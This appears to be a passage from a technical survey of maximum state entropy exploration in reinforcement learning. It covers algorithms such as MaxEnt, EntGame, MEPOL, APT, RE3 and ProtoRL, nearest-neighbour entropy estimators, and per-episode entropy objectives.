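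The experiments also differed from the theory. They minimised the swapped divergence KL(u‖d) instead of maximising entropy, so the reward was proportional to 1/d(s). A state ten times rarer then has ten times the reward, a much steeper increase than with a reward of −log d(s). For Ant, each density estimate used 100,000 steps, so at most one cell in about 1,900 could contain a visit. The estimate can't have been as accurate as the theorem requires, but the agent still covered more ground, which suggests that the algorithm tolerates crude estimates.

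### A forecaster and a sampler

Repeatedly estimating the density is the most wasteful part of MaxEnt. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, by Tiapkin and colleagues, avoids this by treating entropy maximisation as a game between two players. A forecaster assigns probabilities d̄ to the state–action pairs at each time step, and a sampler chooses a policy. The sampler receives log(1/d̄(s,a)) for each pair it visits, so it gains most from visiting pairs to which the forecaster assigned low probability.

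If the sampler's visits have distribution d, its expected gain at one time step is

Σ d(s,a) log(1/d̄(s,a)) = H(d) + KL(d‖d̄).

The forecaster's best response is to set d̄ = d, which gives the sampler a payoff of H(d). The sampler can therefore guarantee itself at most the maximum entropy, summed over time steps.

In the EntGame algorithm, the forecaster only keeps counts. After k episodes, it assigns probability (n + 1)/(k + SA) to a state-action pair visited n times at a given time step. The sampler plans a policy for the resulting reward, with a bonus for transitions it has rarely seen, and follows that policy for one episode. When the game ends, the algorithm outputs an equal mixture of all the sampler's policies.

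We can repeat the A/B/C example, counting only end states. After two visits to A and one each to B and C, the forecast is (3/7, 2/7, 2/7). B and C are more surprising than A, so the sampler goes to one of them, say B. The forecast becomes (3/8, 3/8, 2/8), and the sampler goes to C. It has now visited each state twice. This is the same even spread that MaxEnt reached above, but the sampler needed only two further episodes and no separate density estimates.

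One episode gives a poor estimate of the state distribution of the policy that generated it. But the forecaster only has to estimate the average distribution over all the policies so far, and the sampling errors of different episodes largely cancel. After N episodes their sum grows roughly as √N, so the average error falls as 1/√N, and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. The forecaster's own mistakes add even less error, because its total excess loss over the best fixed forecast grows only as log N. Adding one to every count also keeps the forecasts above zero, so the algorithm does not need to smooth the entropy.

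Zahavy and colleagues showed earlier that MaxEnt can also be read as a game, and they derived an algorithm called MetaEnt. But their game starts from the smoothed entropy, and MetaEnt still needs an accurate density estimate in every round.

### How many episodes the algorithms need

Tiapkin and colleagues compare these algorithms and Toc-UCRL2, which Cheung published in 2019. The table gives the number of episodes sufficient for an error of ε, omitting constants and logarithms. T is the number of steps per episode (H in their paper), and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

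| Algorithm | Episodes |
|---|---|
| MaxEnt | T⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| Toc-UCRL2 | T⁴S²A/ε² + T³S/ε³ |
| MetaEnt | T⁴S²A/(δ²ε²) + T³S/ε³ |
| EntGame | T⁴S²A/ε² + TSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | T²SA/ε² + T⁸S⁴A/ε |

The paper's abstract gives EntGame a leading term of T³S²A/ε², but the theorem and its proof in the appendix establish T⁴. According to the main text, a more refined exploration bonus would remove one factor of T, which may explain the T³ in the abstract. For RegEntGame, one line of the theorem has T³, while the stated total and the appendix both have T².

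The powers of T are the least reliable part of the comparison. The first three algorithms come from settings without a fixed horizon, and Tiapkin and colleagues converted their bounds by substitution. For MetaEnt they also had to assume how many samples density estimation needs. The objectives differ too. EntGame maximises the sum of the entropies at each time step, and an error of ε in a sum of T entropies is a stricter standard than the same error in the entropy of one averaged distribution. The dependence on ε improves much more clearly, from 1/ε⁶ in MaxEnt's bound to 1/ε² in EntGame's.

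EntGame's leading term arises because the sampler must learn the transitions while it plays. RegEntGame reduces this term with a technique from a related problem, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. That objective has a fixed reward, the randomness of each transition, plus an action-entropy bonus. Dynamic programming can solve it, and T⁸S⁴A/ε episodes are enough. But it is a poor substitute for state entropy. When transitions are deterministic, the policy with the highest trajectory entropy chooses actions uniformly at random. In a test on a chain of 31 states where actions failed 10% of the time, this policy behaved almost like a random one, while the policy with the highest state–action entropy covered the states most evenly.

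The action-entropy bonus makes the best policy change smoothly as the estimated transitions change, and it makes the loss from planning with a slightly wrong model proportional to the square of the model's error. An error of about √ε is therefore acceptable, and reaching it takes on the order of 1/ε episodes. RegEntGame first gathers enough data for such a model, using policies that aim for each state at each time step, and then plays the game with the model fixed. The part of the 1/ε² term that remains comes from noise in the visit counts.

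### Is it easier than preparing for every reward?

From this bound, Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that finding a maximum-entropy policy takes fewer samples than reward-free exploration, which must prepare for every possible reward. RegEntGame's leading term grows with S, while any reward-free algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows with S². Tiapkin and colleagues cite a lower bound of T³S²A/ε² for reward-free exploration, but the proof available then gave only T²S²A/ε², for transitions that stay the same at every time step. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved the larger bound for transitions that depend on the time step in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*. Both bounds contain S², so the older proof was enough to establish the difference in S.

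The separation appears only at extreme accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, RegEntGame's second term, T⁸S⁴A/ε, is smaller than T³S²A/ε² only if ε is below 1/(T⁵S²). With ten states and ten steps, ε must be below one ten-millionth. At ordinary accuracies, EntGame has the better bound of the two entropy algorithms.

Solving the easier problem also guarantees less, because its ε is a shortfall in entropy, whereas ε in reward-free exploration is a loss of reward on the worst task. In the earlier example with 1,001 states, a policy within about 0.001 nats of the maximum entropy could miss the only state with a reward.

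If the later reward comes from a known list of moderate length, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs only about T³SA/ε² + T⁴S²A/ε episodes, so the leading term again grows with S. Earlier algorithms had already achieved this. The best of them, from 2024, had the same leading term but a second term of T⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which is larger than the leading term unless ε is very small. Ridel and Cohen's explorer maximises the average log-probability of the state–action pairs instead of entropy. It also replaces the repeated planning of earlier methods with a single run of an online learning algorithm, whose reward changes from episode to episode.

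No one has proved a matching lower bound for entropy maximisation itself. Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that the best possible rate is of order 1/ε. If they are right, even RegEntGame is far from optimal when ε is small.

### Guarantees beyond a table of states

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use when the agent seldom sees the same state twice. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) replaces the table with a limited number of known features that determine the transition probabilities. Its results cover any sufficiently smooth concave objective, including entropy with a small constant added inside the logarithm.

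Their algorithm again uses the gradient of the objective as a reward, but it improves the current policy by one step in each round instead of solving a full planning problem. In one version, the agent gathers new episodes with every new policy, and the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴. Another version gathers one episode per round and keeps it in a replay buffer. Averaging the stored episodes would give the wrong state distribution because they come from older policies, so the algorithm uses the features to work out, one time step after another, how often the current policy would visit each state. The number of episodes then grows as 1/ε², though there is an additional error that depends on the class of policies.

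That rate matches the best earlier results for tabular problems. In *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the total shortfall grows as the square root of the number of episodes, so reaching an average error of ε also takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. Lin and colleagues do not assume that the agent already has data covering the environment, but someone must supply suitable features, and for a robot with a camera, finding those features may be harder than exploring.

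### Computing the policy without rollouts

When the transitions are known, an algorithm can find the policy without running it. Adamczyk and colleagues do this with EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), which maximises the entropy of the stationary distribution over state–action pairs. They assume that taking an action in a given state always has the same result, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that it does not cycle through the states with a fixed period.

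EVE maximises the long-run average of −log d(s,a), minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies, multiplied by 1/β. For a fixed reward r, earlier work had solved this kind of problem with a matrix whose entries are

P(s′|s,a) π₀(a′|s′) exp(β r(s,a)).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales. Let u and v be the left and right eigenvectors for this matrix's largest eigenvalue. The best policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) u(s,a), and with suitable scaling its stationary distribution is d(s,a) = u(s,a) v(s,a). The eigenvectors therefore give the visit frequencies without running the policy and counting visits.

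For maximum entropy, the reward must be −log(u(s,a) v(s,a)), which depends on the eigenvectors it helps to determine. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore look for a solution in which the two agree. Eliminating v leaves a single equation for u. With β = 1, q = log u and M(s′,a′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) π₀(a′|s′), it is

q(s,a) = ½ log Σ M(s′,a′|s,a) exp(q(s′,a′)) − ½ log Σ M(s,a|s″,a″) exp(−q(s″,a″)).

The first sum runs over the pairs that can come next, and the second over the pairs that can come just before. A pair gets a high value if it leads to other high-valued pairs, or if few pairs lead to it. Repeating the update converges to a solution that is unique up to scale whenever β is at least 1.

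The solution still includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. To remove it, EVE makes the new policy the reference and solves the equation again. Keeping the reference policy would incur no penalty, so the new policy's entropy minus its penalty must be at least the reference's entropy. The penalty is never negative, so the entropy cannot fall from one solution to the next.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE on small grid worlds with four actions, including one with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. Averaged over five runs on the cliff grid, EVE came close to log(SA), the upper bound on entropy. It reached higher final entropy with fewer updates than MaxEnt and several methods that repeatedly recompute −log d as a reward. The methods that recomputed the reward oscillated until the researchers blended successive rewards and started each round from the previous value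 estimates. EVE needed neither change, and it produces a single policy rather than a growing collection like MaxEnt's.

The comparison counts updates to the value estimates, not steps in the environment, and EVE has the transition matrix from the start. A convex solver could also use that matrix to find the best policy without rollouts, but the baselines do not include one. In an unknown environment, an agent would first have to explore to learn the matrix, and its model would have to predict both which pairs lead to a given pair and what follows it. If actions have random results, EVE needs another loop of computation, which the grid-world experiments do not test.

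## How is state entropy measured when states are continuous or are images?

MaxEnt and EntGame both rely on estimates of how often the agent visits each state. In a grid world, the agent can count its visits. But a simulated ant with 29 real-valued state variables, or a robot that sees through a camera, almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is zero or one. Instead of counting, researchers have either trained a neural network to estimate the density of visits or measured how far each visited state lies from its nearest neighbours.

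### What goes wrong with counting

An experimenter can count visits to continuous states by dividing the state space into cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of the ant's 29 variables into ten intervals would give 10²⁹ cells. Even after reducing the ant's state to seven numbers, Hazan and colleagues had far more cells than samples.

*SUN* (2026) points out that when every occupied cell holds about one sample, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of occupied cells, so it adds nothing to a count of those cells. Larger cells would hold more samples, but the counts would not show how the samples are spread within each cell. In the paper's illustration, two distributions occupy the same nine cells and both have a cell-based entropy of log 9, although a nearest-neighbour estimate puts their entropies more than 3 nats apart.

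Images make the problem much worse. An 84 × 84 pixel colour image consists of 21,168 numbers, and *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) points out that no algorithm could exhaustively explore all possible images.

A single point in a continuous space usually has probability zero, so the objective becomes the differential entropy

H(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx,

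where f is the density of visits. Within a bounded region, it is highest when the density is the same everywhere, and the maximum is the logarithm of the region's volume. Unlike Shannon entropy, it can be negative. An even spread over an interval of length ½ has an entropy of ln ½ ≈ −0.69 nats.

### Training a model of the density

Lee and colleagues call their method state marginal matching (SMM). They train a network to estimate the density q(s) of the agent's visits and give the agent the reward

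r(s) = log p\*(s) − log q(s),

where p\* is the target distribution. The reward is positive where the agent visits less often than the target requires, and negative where it visits more often. With a uniform target, only −log q(s) matters.

In an experiment with a simulated gripper and a block, the target distribution was uniform over the positions of both, except that states where the block had fallen off the table or the arm was far from it had low probability. An engineer can specify such a target with an ordinary reward function by making p\*(s) proportional to the exponential of the reward.

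Training resembles the game between a forecaster and a sampler in EntGame, with neural networks for both players. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit q to the states in the replay buffer, which come from all policies so far.
2. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward above.
3. Run the new policy and add its transitions to the buffer.

As in MaxEnt, the output is a mixture of all the policies. Fitting q to the full history keeps the policy and the density model from cycling. When Lee and colleagues trained each one against only the latest version of the other in a small grid world, the policy moved to one half of the grid, the density model followed, and the policy moved to the other half. Game theorists call the remedy fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Fictitious play also calls for training the policy against an average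 of past density models, but the larger experiments used only the latest one.

The density model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each state into a short code and reconstructs the state from it. Its estimate of log q(s) is low when the reconstruction is poor, so the agent gets the most reward in states the network reconstructs badly. SMM is therefore closely related to curiosity methods, which reward the agent for prediction errors. Lee and colleagues argue that these curiosity methods also fill the buffer with varied states over the course of training.

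Trained on a real three-fingered robot hand for 100,000 steps, about nine hours, SMM turned a knob through a wider range of angles than soft actor-critic did. But the theory assumes that the network can represent the state distribution of any policy, which is hard to achieve with many variables. Mutti et al. could not get SMM to do significantly better than random actions on their own control tasks. With images, Liu and Abbeel (2021) found in *Behavior From the Void* that pre-training on a count-based bonus was no better than learning the task from scratch. They suspected that modelling pixel-level density was too difficult. Some newer density rewards use diffusion models instead.

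### Distance in place of density

The nearest-neighbour estimator needs no density model. Take N visited states, and let Rᵢ be the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius Rᵢ around state i then contains about a fraction k/N of the visits. If the ball has volume Vᵢ, the density there is roughly k/(NVᵢ). In a crowded area the k-th neighbour is close, so the ball is small and the density high. Averaging the negative logarithm of this density over all samples gives the estimate

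Ĥ = (1/N) Σ ln(NVᵢ/k) + ln k − ψ(k), with Vᵢ = Rᵢᵖ π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1).

Here p is the number of dimensions, Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For fixed N, k and p, only the distances depend on where the agent went, so maximising Ĥ means maximising the average of ln Rᵢ.

The term ln k − ψ(k) corrects a bias. The share of visits inside a ball equals k/N only on average, and because the logarithm is concave, the average logarithm of this share is lower than ln(k/N). Without the correction, the estimate would be too low by 0.58 nats for k = 1 and 0.13 nats for k = 4. With it, the estimate converges to the true entropy as the number of independent samples grows. The correction does not depend on the policy, so algorithms that only maximize the entropy can leave it out.

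Suppose an agent on a line has visited the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. With k = 1, the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and each ball is an interval twice as long as its distance. The estimated density is 1/(4 × 0.2) = 1.25 at the three crowded points and 1/(4 × 1.6) ≈ 0.16 at the isolated one. The entropy estimate is 0.87 nats. Four evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 would raise it to 1.56 nats, so the estimator correctly ranks the evenly spaced set higher. Both estimates are far too high, because a distribution on an interval of length 1 has an entropy of at most 0.

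Several algorithms turn the estimate into a reward for individual states by using ln(1 + distance). The reward is then about 0.095 for each of the three crowded points and 0.588 for the isolated point. Adding 1 keeps the reward from falling to minus infinity when two samples coincide.

### Dimension, dependence and the choice of k

The estimator assumes that the density is nearly constant within each ball, which is hard to achieve in many dimensions. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly inside a large ball and k = 4, a typical small ball has 2% of the large ball's radius in two dimensions, 33% in seven and 72% in 24. In 24 dimensions, a sample's nearest neighbours are therefore spread over much of the space, and halving the small ball's radius would take 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) times as many samples.

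The situation may be better in practice, because a body's joints move together and its states may fill only a small part of the space. Gao, Hou and Lin (2026), in *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, prove that the typical radius scales as (k/N)^(1/s), where s is the local intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of variables. If the states lie on a two-dimensional surface within a 24-dimensional space, s is 2.

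Their result also covers dependent samples, which matters because each state in an episode depends on the one before. The scaling stays the same if this dependence fades exponentially with the time between samples. However, the proof requires all samples to have the same distribution, while a replay buffer mixes states from many policies. The proof also requires k to grow at least as fast as log N, though Gao and colleagues do not show that this is necessary. The algorithms below mostly fix k at 3 or 4.

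A larger k makes each density estimate less noisy but averages the density over a wider area. For large N, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the share of visits inside a ball falls from about 1.28 nats with k = 1 to 0.53 nats with k = 4. In practice the choice of k seems to matter little. Mutti et al. noticed almost no sensitivity to it, and Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, got similar results on a hopping task with values from 1 to 9. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still advises researchers to report k and check other values. It gives about 20 dimensions as a practical limit for a related nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information.

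### MEPOL: following the gradient of the estimate

MEPOL, the algorithm of Mutti et al., raises the entropy estimate directly, without an intrinsic reward. The obstacle is that the estimate depends on states already visited, which do not move when the policy changes. MEPOL therefore keeps the states and their distances fixed and changes how much each state counts:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and find every state's k nearest neighbours. For the simulated ant and humanoid, a batch was 20 episodes of 500 steps.
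2. Give each state an importance weight, which measures how much more likely a changed policy would be to produce the actions that led there. The weight is the product of the ratios between new and old action probabilities along the episode so far, scaled so that all weights add up to one.
3. Estimate the changed policy's entropy by replacing k/N, the share of visits in each ball, with the total weight Wᵢ of the k neighbours.
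4. Adjust the policy by gradient ascent on this estimate until its state distribution is too far from the old one, then gather a new batch.

In full, the weighted estimate is

Ĥ = Σ (Wᵢ/k) ln(Vᵢ/Wᵢ) + ln k − ψ(k),

which equals the ordinary estimate when all weights are 1/N. Its gradient makes the policy more likely to repeat action sequences that led to sparse areas.

The limit in step 4 is called a trust region. MEPOL measures the change as a KL divergence, which it also estimates from the neighbours' weights. The limit is necessary because the weights are products over many steps. If a new policy makes every action just 1% more likely, a state reached after 500 steps has a ratio of about 145 before scaling. A few such states could dominate the estimate, and Mutti et al. show that its variance can become large as the two distributions become more different.

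MEPOL measures entropy over a subset of the state variables that researchers choose. For the ant, the subset was its position and torso orientation, seven numbers in all, though the policy still received all 29 variables. For the humanoid, it was 24 of 47 variables. The subsets excluded velocities because these had sudden spikes, which could distort the distances unless the velocities were rescaled.

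MEPOL's final policies had a higher estimated entropy than MaxEnt's. That comparison favours MEPOL because it optimises the same estimate, so the researchers also counted visits on a two-dimensional grid. The ant's entropy on this grid was 3.67 with MEPOL, 1.92 with MaxEnt and 1.86 with random actions. MEPOL also raised its estimate in a grid world with 200 dimensions, but the researchers reported no separate measure for that test.

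### APT, RE3 and ProtoRL: a reward for each image

Euclidean distance between raw images poorly reflects how similar two states are. Two images of a robot in the same pose can have very different pixels if the background changes colour. Three algorithms from 2021 therefore pass each image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a shorter list of features, and measure distances between the features. The algorithms are APT (active pre-training) by Liu and Abbeel, RE3 (random encoders for efficient exploration) by Seo and colleagues, and ProtoRL by Yarats and colleagues.

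All three give each state its own reward and train the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm can reuse old transitions because it recomputes their rewards whenever it draws them from the buffer. The neighbours also come from the buffer, so the reward depends on states visited by many past policies as well as the current one.

| Algorithm | Reward | Where it looks for neighbours | Features |
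|---|---|---|---|
| APT | log(1 + average over the k nearest distances) | A random minibatch from the replay buffer | 15, from an encoder that keeps learning |
| RE3 | log(1 + distance to the k-th neighbour), usually with k = 3 | The whole replay buffer | From a random encoder that never changes |
| ProtoRL | Distance to the third neighbour | 2,048 candidates | 128, from an encoder that keeps learning |

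APT trains its encoder by contrastive learning. It makes two copies of each image, shifts them slightly and changes their colours, then trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to give different images different features. Liu and Abbeel found that averaging over all k nearest neighbours was more stable than using only the k-th. Their formula also raises each distance to the power of the number of features, because the volume of a ball grows as its radius raised to that power. APT divides the reward by its running average to keep its scale steady.

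RE3 encodes images with a convolutional network whose random weights are never trained. Even without training, such a network gives similar features to images with similar layouts. For the simulated hopper, Seo and colleagues showed that neighbours in feature space looked much like neighbours in the true state space. Because the encoder never changes, RE3 computes each image's features once, stores them with the transition, and can compare a state with everything in the buffer.

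ProtoRL trains its encoder together with 512 prototypes, which are reference points in feature space. For each image, the network predicts which prototypes the next image will belong to. A constraint gives each prototype an equal share of every minibatch, so the network cannot assign all images to one prototype. The algorithm then draws candidates for each prototype and keeps the four most recent, which gives the 2,048 candidates in the table.

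These candidates are meant to solve a problem with random minibatches. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 states in a buffer lie in a newly discovered room. A random sample of 512 contains about one of them on average, and none at all 36% of the time. The third-nearest neighbour of a state in that room is then usually in another room, so the distance to it hardly reflects how often the agent has visited the new one. Yarats and colleagues found that their candidates gave less variable estimates. But the candidates are not a random sample of the buffer, so the distances to them do not strictly estimate its density. ProtoRL also rewards the distance itself instead of its logarithm, which gives more weight to isolated states than the entropy formula does.

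### "Evenly" depends on the features

When states are continuous, the choice of coordinates can change which policy has the highest entropy. Renaming the states in a finite set has no such effect. Suppose an agent moves between 0 and 1, and we describe its position x by the feature y = x². If the agent visits all values of x evenly, the differential entropy is 0 nats in x, the highest possible value, but −0.31 nats in y. To visit all values of y evenly, the agent has to spend three quarters of its time where x is above 0.5, and the entropy in x then falls to −0.19 nats. Someone therefore has to choose between x and y before we can say which policy's visits are more even.

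In general, if a smooth, invertible encoder g maps x to y, then

H(y) = H(x) + E[ln |det J(x)|],

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives and E is the average over visited states. The extra term rewards the agent for staying where the encoder stretches the space. If the encoder only changes units, say from metres to centimetres, the term is the same everywhere and the best policy stays the same.

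Practical algorithms are sensitive even to units. If one variable ranges over hundreds and another between 0 and 1, the first largely determines which samples count as neighbours. The reward ln(1 + distance) also depends on scale. In the four-point example, the reward for the isolated point is about 6.2 times the reward for a crowded one. Multiplying all positions by 100 reduces this ratio to 1.8.

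An encoder may also discard information. If it gives a standing robot and a jumping robot the same features, the agent gets no extra reward for learning to jump. Researchers sometimes discard variables on purpose. For a task that required the ant to travel far from its starting point, Mutti et al. pre-trained the policy to maximise entropy over the ant's horizontal position alone. This can be useful, but it requires guessing which variables will matter for the later task.

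Another difficulty is that the features are learned from the agent's own experience. Yarats and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the encoder needs varied data to learn good features, and the agent needs good features to find varied data. In a maze experiment in *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), an agent called RIG learned from images using a VAE trained on its own observations. It got stuck at the first U-turn because the VAE had no useful representation of the poorly explored area beyond. Skew-Fit and DRAG, which give rare observations more weight when training the VAE, both got past the turn.

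### How much does the encoder matter?

Ablations, which change one part of an algorithm at a time, give conflicting results on whether to train the encoder. Liu and Abbeel replaced APT's contrastive encoder with a fixed random one and compared scores on 26 Atari games after pre-training and brief training with each game's reward. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, the median fell from 43.5 to 31.4. Learning without pre-training scored 28.4. Choosing neighbours at random instead of by distance scored even lower, at 19.6, so the reward depends on finding neighbours that are close. Each variant had only three runs.

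Seo and colleagues found the opposite. In simulated control tasks with a reward, their random encoder led to faster learning than a contrastive encoder or one trained to predict the agent's actions. It also did better than a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They attribute this to the random encoder's stability. When an encoder keeps learning, the distance between two old states changes even if the agent has gone nowhere new, and so does the reward based on that distance. The random encoder also did better than the contrastive one on average over six Atari games, so the difference between Atari and robot simulations does not fully explain the disagreement.

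Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. The Atari agents in *Behavior From the Void* trained for 250 million steps without a reward, whereas Seo and colleagues mostly added the exploration bonus to a task reward from the start. The studies also used different learning algorithms. Scores on later tasks test an entropy measure only indirectly, since they also depend on how the policy learns once it has a reward.

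Seo and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the hopper environment by pre-training agents on images alone, without a reward, and then estimating the entropy of the simulator's own state variables, which the agents never saw. The random encoder led to higher entropy than the contrastive encoder or the one that predicted actions, though again with only three runs. Yarats and colleagues also measured coverage of the simulator's states, by counting visits on a grid, and found that ProtoRL achieved higher entropy than their own implementation of APT. Neither group compared RE3 with ProtoRL. A random encoder is therefore a strong baseline, but these results do not establish whether training the encoder is worthwhile.

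Contrastive learning also needs suitable ways to alter its inputs. Shifting an image or changing its colours makes no sense in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent receives a compact code instead of an image. The contrastive version did poorly there, while RE3 still worked.

### What later work uses

Random and hand-picked features remain common. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses the RE3 reward for imitation learning and fixes the encoder for the same reason, to keep distances between states constant. Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, also measure novelty with RE3's random encoder. Their agent did slightly worse when they replaced this measure with one based on prediction errors. Ashlag and colleagues compute ln(1 + distance) from the raw state, an encoding of it or selected variables, so the user still has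 to choose the space in which to measure distance. *K-Myriad* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour estimate to train a group of agents in parallel.

Another approach is to learn a distance that reflects how states behave rather than how they look. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that use rewards and transitions to place similar states close together, which helps them ignore visual distractions. The bisimulation metric, for example, makes two states close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar next states. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) adapts this metric to tasks with rare rewards and bases an exploration reward on it.

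Bisimulation distance is difficult to use in reward-free exploration. If every reward is zero, the standard distance between any two states is also zero, because all states give the same reward now and later. A reward-free version would need another way to distinguish states, such as the number of steps it takes to get from one to another, and that choice would again determine what counts as an even spread.

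When a simulator provides the true state, researchers can at least check the result in a space they understand. *SUN* estimates entropy over the entire buffer with k = 10 and treats discrete variables separately. It groups the samples by action and set of active contacts, then adds the Shannon entropy of the groups to the average nearest-neighbour estimate within them. A robot learning from a camera in the real world usually has no true state to check against.

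## Which visits should be even: those of one episode, one policy or the whole dataset?

Suppose a hallway leads to two rooms, and an episode leaves an agent time for two room visits. Over many episodes, there are several ways to visit both rooms equally often. The table gives the entropy of the room visits for four of them:

| Behaviour | Whole dataset | Policy in use | Single episode |
|---|---|---|---|
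| Toss a coin before each visit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits on average |
| Go left, then right | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Alternate between two policies: left twice, then right twice in the next episode | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Use two agents, one that always goes left and one that always goes right | 1 bit | 0 bits for each agent | 0 bits |

All four datasets are equally even, so the choice between these behaviours depends on what we need besides data. A policy that will be trained further should explore by itself, and a robot that gets only one attempt needs to visit states evenly within that attempt. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) lists eleven algorithms for maximising state entropy, including MaxEnt, SMM, MEPOL, APT, RE3 and ProtoRL. Four of them produce a mixture of policies and seven a single policy,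 but all eleven aim for visits that are even when averaged over repeated runs, not within each episode.

### Even visits within one episode

Let d_h(s) be the fraction of its time that the agent spends in state s during one particular episode h. Averaging d_h over many episodes gives the policy's state distribution d. The usual objective is the entropy of this average, H(d). Mutti, De Santi and Restelli propose maximising the average entropy of the individual episodes instead, E[H(d_h)]. The two are related by

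H(d) = E[H(d_h)] + E[KL(d_h‖d)].

The last term is the average divergence of an episode's visits from the overall average. It is never negative, so the average entropy of single episodes can't exceed the entropy of the average visits. The agent that tosses a coin visits the same room twice in half of its episodes. Those episodes each have a divergence of 1 bit and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.5 bits, which is the gap in the table.

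Remembering earlier states does not help with the first objective. Take any policy with memory, and let dₜ(s,a) be the probability that it is in state s at time step t and takes action a. A Markovian policy can copy its visits by choosing actions with probability

πₜ(a|s) = dₜ(s,a)/dₜ(s).

Both policies start from the same state distribution. If their state distributions match at one time step, they take each action in each state equally often at that step, so their state distributions also match at the next. The distributions therefore match at every step, and so do the discounted, stationary and finite-horizon distributions.

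The copy can still produce different episodes from the original. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a left and a right room, picking the first at random and then always visiting the other. Its second choice is left half the time, so its Markovian copy also goes left half the time at that step, wherever it went before. The copy therefore visits the same room twice in half of its episodes, which the original agent never does.

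For the second objective, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal. We can treat the whole history so far as the state and give a single reward of H(d_h) at the end of the episode. This reward is fixed, so the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a deterministic solution. No fixed reward on the original states could express this objective.

A Markovian policy may have to randomise where the right action depends on what happened earlier. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli show that if the policy chooses the right action with probability p, it loses at least (1 − p)(H₁ − H₂) of entropy on average, where H₁ is the highest entropy the episode can still reach and H₂ is the next highest. At the second room choice, p is ½, H₁ is 1 bit and H₂ is 0, so the loss is 0.5 bits.

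An agent can sometimes use a clock instead of memory. To go left and then right, it only has to know which visit comes next. If nothing in the environment is random, a fixed sequence of actions produces the best episode, and a Markovian policy that depends on the time step can follow it. But suppose a faulty door sends the agent into a random room on its first visit. An agent with only a clock can't know which room it has missed, so it averages 0.5 bits of entropy per episode, while an agent with memory still gets 1 bit every time.

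### How hard is it to use memory well?

Treating each history as a state turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but one with an enormous number of states. With three states and nine steps there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sequences of states, and with 100 states and 100 steps there are 10²⁰⁰. The agent doesn't need to remember the order of its visits, because the final entropy depends only on how often it was in each state. Nine visits can be divided among three states in just 55 ways, but for 100 visits and 100 states there are still about 5 × 10⁵⁸ ways.

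Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found it in polynomial time could also solve 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, and every other problem in NP, so such an algorithm exists only if P = NP. The result concerns the worst case and does not rule out finding good approximate policies.

They computed exact solutions for two very small environments and averaged the results over 100 runs. 3State is a reduced version of the two rooms, with a middle state, a state on either side and episodes of nine steps. The policy with memory always followed an optimal path, turning left if it had come from the right and vice versa. The best policy without memory chose at random in the middle and often did worse. River Swim has three states and episodes of ten steps, and its far state is hard to reach. Both policies were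 equally good at reaching it, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other two states.

The memoryless policies in these tests also couldn't use the time step to choose actions, so the advantage of memory looks larger than it would against Markovian policies that can. According to the researchers, policies that use the time step give similar results when the environment is random.

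They also suggest four ways to make the problem tractable. The policy could depend on only the last few states. Two are enough in 3State, but in River Swim any window shorter than the whole episode loses some entropy. The agent could instead keep a fading count for each state, multiplying all counts by a factor λ at every step and adding one for the current state. With λ = 0.9, a visit ten steps ago counts for 0.35. A recurrent neural network could learn its own summary of the history. Finally, the agent could use tree search, simulating many possible continuations before each action and taking the first step of the most promising one.

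Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) developed the tree-search idea in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*. Their agent keeps a running discounted count of its visits to each state–action pair, which they prove is all the memory it needs. Before each step, it runs 4,000 search iterations in a simulator and scores each simulated episode by the entropy of its visits.

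They compared tree search with random actions and with the policy that is optimal for average visits. The table gives their scores for single episodes, averaged over ten runs, where lower is better:

| Policy | FrozenLake | Taxi | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Optimal for average visits | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Tree search | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

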